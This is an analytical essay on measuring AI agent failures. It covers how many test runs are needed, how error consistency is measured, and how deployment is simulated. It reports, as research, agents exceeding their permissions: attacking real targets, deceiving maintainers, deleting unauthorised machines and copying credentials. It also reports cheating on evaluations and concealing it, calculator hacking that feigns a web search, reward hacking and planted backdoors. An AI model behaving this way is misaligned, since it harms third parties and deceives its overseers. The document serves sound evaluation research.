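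The choice of tasks also limits what the experiments can show about violations. A chemistry question gives a model no rule to break, so wrong answers on GPQA are presumably nearly all slips. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developer intended. They believe the second gap was not significant in their tasks. But they worry that it would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because variance and the first gap would both go to zero as models became more capable.

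Reward hacking is the obvious example. If training rewards a high score however the model gets it, a more capable model may cheat more consistently, which would lower its error-incoherence. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues therefore advise worrying relatively more about reward hacking, so they too consider the remaining systematic failures an important problem.

### The critics and the replies

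The paper originally called its measure simply "incoherence", and that name drew much of the criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A highly capable model could be rated very incoherent because its variance, though tiny, was larger than its bias, but this would be no reason to expect it to pursue its goals haphazardly.

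One of the researchers agreed with some of the points, acknowledged that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. Another reply defended the extreme example on the grounds that if a model's errors were nearly all variance, any unintended goal it pursued would at least differ between runs and over time. This is reassuring about harm that requires the same goal across many runs, but much less reassuring about harm a single run can do, such as deleting a database.

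The same critique disputed the results on model size. According to the critique, errors in most of the experiments became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models grew. It cited Google's Gemma 3 models, whose error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The reply was that the conclusion about size depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the result on length the most robust.

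Critics have questioned that result too, and one objection is that it is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. As stated, this is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence is 1 − q, so it falls as the failure rate q rises.

A better objection is that longer runs may end in more varied answers because of how the question is built. Perhaps a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long chain can make any of them look plausible. The result would then be weak evidence about the model. Comparing long and short runs on the same question holds its overall difficulty fixed but does not rule this out. The objection matters most for claims about why errors become inconsistent. Someone who only wants to know whether failures on long tasks will repeat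 can still use the correlation.

Another complaint is that error-incoherence groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent slips when it loses track of an important instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier, or when it never looks for a fact it could have found with one command. It may also take everything relevant into account and still choose the harmful action, which can be a violation.

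The critic also proposed a test to tell the three kinds of failure apart. If repeating the important information just before the decision prevents the failure, the agent had lost track of that information. If giving the agent a prompt or a tool for requesting more information prevents it, the agent had failed to look. Failures that remain after both changes belong to the last group. The critic predicted that forgetting accounts for most of the inconsistency in long runs, but did not run the test. If the prediction is right, many failures that look random are systematic, and training like OpenAI's against forgotten instructions may reduce them. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that describing complex inconsistent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem.

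### Tasks that agents always fail

Agents' results on a large benchmark suggest a different balance. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in which agents use applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. For each model and task with all three runs available, Lee recorded whether the model always passed, always failed or had mixed results. The last column of the table is calculated from his counts.

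| Result over three runs | Model–task pairs | Share of pairs | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passed | 286 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Sometimes failed | 515 | 22.5% | 15% |
| Always failed | 1,485 | 65.0% | 85% |

About 85% of the failed runs were therefore on tasks the model failed in all three attempts. If we score each run as a pass or a failure and correct for the small number of runs, error-incoherence over the whole benchmark is only about 10%.

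The failures were somewhat less consistent than these figures suggest. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the "always failed" pairs would have succeeded at least once with more runs. Pass/fail scores also hide differences between failures, such as when an agent deletes the wrong file in one run and misreads a date in the next. Lee found that the model used nearly the same set of tools in all three runs in only about a quarter of the pairs that always failed.

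Lee attributes the constant failures to a lack of capability. A missing ability is a stable cause, so these failures are systematic, and almost any test run on the task will reveal them. But Lee's remedy is a better model, which is much harder to provide than a simple adjustment. The optimists are therefore right that these failures are easier to find, but not that they are easier to fix.

As models improve, a larger share of their failures occurs on tasks they sometimes complete. Lee's figures for individual models imply that this share was only about 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed 3.5% of its runs, and about 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 43.5%. This is partly because a strong model has fewer impossible tasks left. How consistent an agent's failures look therefore depends partly on how hard the benchmark is for that agent, and a set of very easy or very hard tasks can misrepresent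 the failures that users will meet.

### How a capable agent drifts off course

Lee used the 515 mixed pairs to study why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. Each pair has the same model and task, so any difference in outcome must come from what happened during the run. For each task, he defined a "canonical" set of tools as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, he excluded runs by the model under study and all related models. He then scored every run's overlap with this set by dividing the number of tools in both the run and the set by the number in either.

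Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference became statistically detectable only at the three-quarter mark of a run. A step outside the canonical set also made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it. In one example, a model had to create a milestone in a software project. Its successful run took six steps. A failed run began with the same first five steps, then fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more calls outside the canonical set, and ended without writing the required file.

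The difference can appear late even though Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, because two runs can use different words early on and still choose the same tools for a long time. Early variation in the text may do little harm until it changes what the agent does.

Lee calls the drift a cause of failure, which goes further than the evidence allows. An agent that is already failing for some other reason may try unusual tools because it is stuck, and Lee concedes that an unobserved feature of a run could affect both which tools the agent uses and whether it succeeds. He estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest scores at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but he has not tried it. If he is right, which runs drift is random, but the tendency of one deviation to lead to another is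 a stable property of the agent. A developer could reduce that tendency without being able to predict any particular failure.

### Newer evidence that failures recur

Several other 2026 studies found strong patterns in failures that might have looked random. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school-level word problems that the models nearly always solve. For each of nine problem templates, the researchers generated about 100,000 versions by changing the names and numbers. In the three clearest cases, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures on a template. One of OpenAI's small open models failed mainly when a problem contained the fraction 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

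Kim and colleagues conclude that language models' failures are systematic rather than random, but their method favours that conclusion. They counted a failure only when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong, which excludes many chance errors. The failures were also much less concentrated on some templates than on others. Still, the result fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that larger models make more consistent errors on easy questions. The few errors that remain on short, easy problems may be mostly ones the model makes repeatedly, while long tasks give runs more opportunity to diverge.

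The same agent can also fail both consistently and inconsistently. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), an agent set up computer simulations of materials. Its runs varied little when the instructions were simple and explicit, but a lot when the task required more inference. Yet on one task, about the movement of lithium ions, all five runs in the basic configuration contained errors that gave plausible but wrong results. This was partly because software manuals leave out much that a human expert would know. Adding a component that turned this implicit knowledge into explicit directions reduced the errors significantly, so in this case developers could fix a stable cause without retraining the model.

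However, a recurring failure won't necessarily be fixed. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent attempted 500 tasks in sequence and tried to learn a lesson from each failure. It failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures closely resembled at least one later failure. Another model measured this resemblance by comparing texts, and failures on the same type of task tend to look alike anyway. Even so, the agent made many related mistakes despite the lessons it tried to learn.

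None of these studies shows whether the most capable agents now in use fail mostly systematically or mostly randomly. Hägele and colleagues worked in the summer of 2025, the strongest model in Lee's data is Claude Opus 4.5, and Kim and colleagues tested small models on mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a comparable decomposition for the frontier models of late 2026. A new study would be more informative if it included tasks in which a rule blocks the work and counted slips and violations separately in each context. It could then show whether violations become more consistent as models improve, which Hägele and colleagues fear may happen when the training objective is wrong.

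## How many test runs does it take to catch a failure that happens only sometimes?

An agent with a stable tendency to break a rule may still follow it in most runs, so one test on the right task may miss the failure. Repeating the test helps, and the same short calculation gives the number of repetitions needed for both systematic and random failures.

### From one run to many

Suppose each test run shows the failure with probability p, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others. If every run uses the same context, p is the elicitation probability in that context. If each run draws a fresh context from the test mix, p is the detection rate. One run misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

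chance of seeing the failure at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs in 2% of runs will appear once in 50 runs on average, but the chance that all 50 runs miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A 50-run test therefore has only about a 64% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 runs, the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is at most 0.05 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3).

| Failure rate per run (p) | Chance of seeing it in 50 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
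|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 1,497 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

For small p, the last column is close to 3/p, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to catch.

### What a clean test rules out

A tester can use the same formula to bound the failure rate after seeing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of all passing. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the solution is p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, n runs would show at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n.

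Suppose a developer finds the 2% failure, retrains the model and wants to show that the rate is now below 0.2%. Another 149 clean runs would only show that it is below about 2%, which is some evidence that the retraining helped but little evidence of how much. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 3/0.002 = 1,500 clean runs. Even a successful fix will often fail this test, since at a new rate of 0.1%, 1,500 runs will include at least one failure 78% of the time. A developer who wants to allow for one failure needs to plan for about 2,400 runs from the start.

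Trying several fixes in turn weakens the evidence further. If a developer tests five ineffective fixes with 149 runs each, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show no failures.

### Violations at intermediate rates

Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, show that agents often break rules at rates between almost never and almost always. These calculations would matter less if the rates were usually near either extreme.

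AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. One of them refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

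AISI's counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). At those rates, ten runs would reveal the behaviour at least once about 90% of the time for Mythos 5 but only 25% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no such behaviour in the other five models, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, the upper bound on any one model's rate would be 28%, which is higher than Mythos 5's observed rate.

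These runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The contexts also differed. In some runs, a prompt error led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The 21% is therefore an average over different situations, and the rate may have been much higher in some than in others.

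It is also debatable whether all of these actions were violations. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a further test, this time in simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. The less often a model does this, the more runs a test needs to catch it. If one model did it in 30% of runs and another in 6%, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take nine runs with the first model and 49 with the second.

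OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorised target pointed the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's failure rates as 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra. Both results can be right, because each rate applies to the contexts tested. How much the 0% rules out also depends on the number of runs. If there were no failures in 50 runs, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

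At every non-zero rate above, about a hundred runs of the right test would catch the failure with 95% probability. This supports the optimists, but the sample is biased because failures have to be fairly frequent for a test of this size to reveal them. A violation that occurs in one run out of 10,000 would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in AISI's 122 runs.

### Noticing the failure

The detection formula also assumes that someone recognises the failure when it happens. AISI's live-internet incident began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, after its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

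If a checker detects only a share s of the failures, the chance of detecting a failure in each run falls from p to s · p. With s = 0.8, catching a failure that occurs in 2% of runs with 95% probability takes 186 runs instead of 149, and after 1,500 runs without an alarm, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25% instead of 0.2%.

Estimating s is difficult in practice. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, another language model searched the records of agents' runs for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI checked this monitor against cases people had identified by hand, but treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

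Asking the agents instead was unreliable. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either.

A checker can also raise false alarms. If it flags 1% of runs that contain no failure, a 1,500-run test with no failures still produces about 15 records that a person has to read. Making the checker less sensitive would reduce this work but would probably also lower s.

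### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model in wide use may handle billions of requests, so a failure can happen regularly even if it is too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. They measured each query's probability of producing the failure, because a pass-or-fail score gives the same result whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added queries.

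Most of the researchers' misuse experiments concerned requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they chose one specific harmful answer in advance and computed, token by token, the probability that the model would produce it. This takes only a single pass through the model, even when the probability is tiny.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a pattern among the most dangerous queries. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, and it can be written as 10⁻ᵏ. Among the most dangerous queries, k shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Equivalently, the score −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger n. They justified this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics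 that deals with the largest values in a sample.

In the following hypothetical example, a developer measures the first two rows, sees k fall from 9 to 6, and assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with each row.

| Number of queries (n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

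The researchers tested such forecasts on four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, the figure was 86%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

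A tenfold error is large for a tester, because it is the difference between needing 149 runs and 1,497, even though it is small for quantities that range over many powers of ten.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned choices, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, then measured how likely each set was to make the assistant choose such options. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers warned that the answers might not reflect behaviour in more open-ended situations.

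Another of their forecasts concerned the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful answer:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the detection formula with a separate probability for each query. The aggregate risk can be high even when each probability is low. If a million runs each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing, about ten will fail, but a test of 1,500 runs would have only a 1.5% chance of catching the failure beforehand.

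These forecasts all assume that the test queries and the real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, but noted that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may use it in new settings. The forecasts can therefore compensate for having too few test queries, but not for test queries that leave out the context that triggers the failure.

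Applying the method to agents would also take a lot of computation. An agent can break a rule through many sequences of actions, so there is no single text whose probability a researcher could compute in advance. The closest experiment in the paper counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. This required sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers. With agents, each of those answers would be a whole run. Jones and colleagues suggested sampling less from queries that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

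More recent work has used larger tests or allocated runs more carefully. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's alignment in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. If a particular failure never appeared in 54,000 independent runs, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at one in 18,000. AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. With either approach, the tests still need to resemble real use.

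### What five runs per task can show

Most agent evaluations are far smaller. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Their outcome consistency score measures how often an agent gets the same result on repeated attempts. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

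Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The types of action the agents took varied less from run to run than the order in which they took them.

Five runs per task are enough to show that many tasks have mixed outcomes, but too few to estimate any one task's failure rate precisely. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time. After five clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the task's failure rate is still 45%. This bound comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few runs.

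Small samples also make agents look more consistent than they are. If the true success rate on a task is s, the expected consistency score from K runs is (2s − 1)² + 4s(1 − s)/K. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 0 with unlimited runs, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. One that succeeds 90% of the time would score 0.64 with unlimited runs, but averages about 0.71 with five. The agents found to have low consistency are therefore, if anything, even less consistent than measured.

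Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to verify a customer's identity. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. But 26 tasks with five runs each give only 130 runs per model. If the runs were independent, a violation that occurs in 1% of runs would have a 73% chance of appearing at least once, and one that occurs in 0.2% would have only a 23% chance. These chances would be lower if the violation depended on the task, because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks.

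### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

One run per context would be enough if an agent always did the same thing in the same context. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee consistent behavior. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever they could, and outcomes still varied.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Computers that run language models keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions and divide them among many processors. The order can depend on how the processors schedule the work and on how many other users' requests the server is handling.

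The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the runs diverge from there. The reasoning models in the study also did not let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues left them at their default settings.

Perfect repeatability would not solve the tester's problem either. Running an identical calculation a thousand times gives the same result every time and doesn't show what a slightly different request would produce. A test at temperature 0 may also miss failures that start with a less probable token, which users at a higher temperature will sometimes encounter. Rabanser and colleagues therefore warn that their setting may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

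### The price of a repetition

A chatbot can answer a question in seconds, so 1,500 repetitions take little time. Agents take longer. Rabanser and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for each GAIA task, and 1,500 runs of that length take 250 hours of running time. If each run takes eight hours, the total is 12,000 hours. A developer can finish sooner by doing many runs at once, but still has to pay for all of them.

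The amount of computation needed is also hard to predict. It varied considerably between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, and many models took far more actions on difficult tasks. Each run also needs a fresh environment, with files, accounts and databases restored to their original state. Otherwise, one run can affect the next, as it did in AISI's live-internet test.

Cutting runs short saves money but changes what the test measures. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. An agent that reaches the limit early may never encounter the obstacle that would have led it to break a rule.

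Starting from the middle of a run can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The agent that rarely reaches a blocked permission, but usually breaks the rule when it does, has a 4.5% chance of breaking it in a run from the start of the task and a 90% chance in a run from the moment of the block. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the violation, a tester needs 66 runs from the start but only two from the block. However, the tester has to know where to restart, and even a faithful replay may not repeat the misbehaviour.

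### Equal rates, unequal follow-up

Failures that happen only sometimes take more test runs to detect, whether they are random or systematic. To compare the two kinds, suppose two agents each fail in 2% of runs overall. One fails randomly, with a 2% chance on every task. The other fails systematically, half the time on 4% of tasks and never on the rest. If a tester picks 50 different tasks at random and runs each once, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 64% for both agents.

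After the first failure, the systematic agent is much easier to study. Running the same task five more times gives a 97% chance of seeing the failure again, while the random agent requires 149 runs for a 95% chance. Checking a fix also takes fewer runs. If the tester has correctly identified the 4% of tasks where the systematic agent fails, a failure rate below 5% on those tasks means an overall rate below 0.2%. Showing this takes 59 runs on those tasks without a failure, compared with about 1,500 runs for the random agent.

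The systematic failure is harder to catch than the random one if the tester draws only five tasks and runs each ten times. The chance of seeing the random failure is still 64%, but the chance of seeing the systematic one drops to 18%, because the five tasks will probably not include any on which the agent fails. This would happen even if the failure were not intermittent. If the systematic agent failed every time on 2% of tasks, its overall failure rate would be the same, but the tester would have only a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

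## Can tests find a failure that appears only in certain contexts?

Suppose two agents each fail in one real run out of 1,000. The first fails at random, with a 0.1% chance in every context. The second fails every time in one context, which accounts for 0.1% of real use, and never fails elsewhere. By the detection formula, a developer who tests either agent on 3,000 runs drawn from real use has a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

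The two failures are no longer equally hard to find when the tester chooses the contexts. If 10% of the tests use the context that triggers the systematic failure, about 30 runs give a 95% chance of catching that failure but only a 3% chance of catching the random one. If the tests omit that context, no number of runs will reveal the systematic failure, but 3,000 runs will probably still reveal the random one.

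| Share of tests in the critical context | Runs for a 95% chance, systematic | Runs for a 95% chance, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% (as in real use) | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,995 |
| None | no number is enough | 2,995 |

A tester will usually find the systematic failure sooner than the random one if its context makes up a larger share of the tests than of real use. If the context makes up a smaller share of the tests, the tester will find the systematic failure later or never.

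A tester can find such a failure without guessing the whole context, by making each possible condition common in the tests. Suppose an agent deletes a backup whenever it meets a full disk, an expired password and an ambiguous file name together. If each condition holds independently in 1% of real runs, the combination occurs once in a million runs, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3 million runs. If the tester independently makes each condition hold in half of the tests, the combination occurs in one test out of eight, and 23 tests give the same chance. If the tester does this for the disk and the file name but leaves expired passwords at 1%, the number rises to about 1,200. If passwords never expire in the test environment, the failure can't occur there.

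### Failures tied to a context

Researchers can deliberately train models to fail only in certain contexts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 unwanted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, but others depend on the situation. A model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it classifies its task as generating synthetic data. In scenarios the researchers designed to bring out each behaviour, every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

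Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had already built models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger is present. Betley and colleagues (2025) had found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly, which they called emergent misalignment. In one version of their experiment, the misbehaviour appeared only with a trigger, so someone testing the model without it would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

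These experiments show that context-bound failures are possible, but not that they are common, because the researchers planted the triggers themselves. OpenAI's records of its own coding agents are better evidence of what ordinary failures are like. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes how a monitoring model flagged misaligned behaviour in agents' runs. OpenAI grouped the flagged cases by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action, and after human review these groups covered 86.4% of the cases. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor in several recognisable situations, such as when the user was only asking questions and the agent made changes anyway. The high coverage is not surprising, since OpenAI derived the groups from the flagged cases, but a failure with no particular trigger would be hard to describe in this way.

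OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two runs that went wrong after the agent met an obstacle. In one, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and removed working files. In the other, a job could not read its files in cloud storage, so the agent searched hidden credential stores and copied login credentials to another machine without permission. OpenAI also observed that such effects could be more pronounced when the instructions stressed persistence. A test suite in which every machine exists and every file opens would give the agent no reason to do either.

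### Replaying real conversations

Tests can cover contexts that nobody has thought of by taking them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays the openings of real conversations through an unreleased model. Because nobody has to imagine the test cases, the number of contexts covered grows with computation rather than human effort.

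*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to forecast how often a new model will fail. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next response, in an environment that resembles the real product. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades each response for known kinds. The share of responses with a given failure is the forecast for that failure. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

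In the notation used earlier, the method is meant to make the test mix T(x) equal to the real mix D(x). It is also meant to bring q(x), the probability of eliciting the failure in a test, close to p(x), the probability in real use. One reason to expect q(x) to be close to p(x) is that GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts before OpenAI released the model. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the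 team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

Their headline result covers 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two.

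Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, because its difficult prompts didn't reach the contexts where models produce it. The prompts drew no extremist content from any of the four models, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate was low but did change. It rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

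The simulation did less well when small changes were included. Over all 27 changes in disallowed content, it predicted the direction correctly 20 times, while the difficult prompts did so 16 times. Compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the researchers' main statistical measure. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

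Even so, the simulation's median error was only a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns would be about 15 or 7. In most categories, that is probably accurate enough for deciding whether to release a model, provided the developer can tolerate an occasional much larger error.

### What a sample of real use leaves out

A representative sample contains rare contexts only as often as they occur in real use. OpenAI said its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

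The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds. They calculate that this rules out only kinds that occur in at least 3 turns per 100,000, and only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

They suggest that future simulations could deliberately include more of the contexts where misbehaviour is likely, and then correct for the distortion. The correction gives each test result a weight of D(x) / T(x):

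deployment rate = Σ T(x) · [D(x) / T(x)] · p(x)

In the example that opened this section, the critical context makes up 0.1% of real use and 10% of the tests, so each failure there has a weight of 0.01. The agent fails in 10% of the tests, and the weighted estimate is 10% × 0.01 = 0.1%, which is the true deployment rate. A developer can therefore find the failure quickly and still estimate its rate accurately. But the weight is undefined if T(x) is zero, so the correction can't help with contexts that the tests leave out.

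OpenAI's sample excluded conversations with attached files, those from business customers and outside developers, and those whose owners had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Each replay also produced only one new response, so a failure that needs a further exchange with the user might not appear, although early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. If a new agent can work unattended overnight, users will give it overnight tasks, and earlier records may contain almost nothing like them.

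The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during this period, which may explain part of the variation. But the finding suggests that the rate depends heavily on what users are doing, and the researchers concluded that the most recent conversations may be the best to replay.

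### Calculator hacking

A behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking shows that this method can work very well but can also fail badly. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking, in use from November 2025, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes it as something the model learned, so it counts as a systematic failure.

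Williams and colleagues found retrospectively that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT that they knew of over the whole period. The result is encouraging, but detecting one common behaviour is weak evidence about the chance of detecting a rare one.

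The behaviour was also fairly easy to provoke. Sheahan and Carroll replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, when models were much less capable. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. Apparently the behaviour did not depend on anything specific to the conversations of late 2025, and an outside auditor with access to the model could have found it.

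OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists calculator hacking among the deceptive behaviours tested before release, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". With GPT-5.2, it had occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 real turns. The revised forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for any category. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

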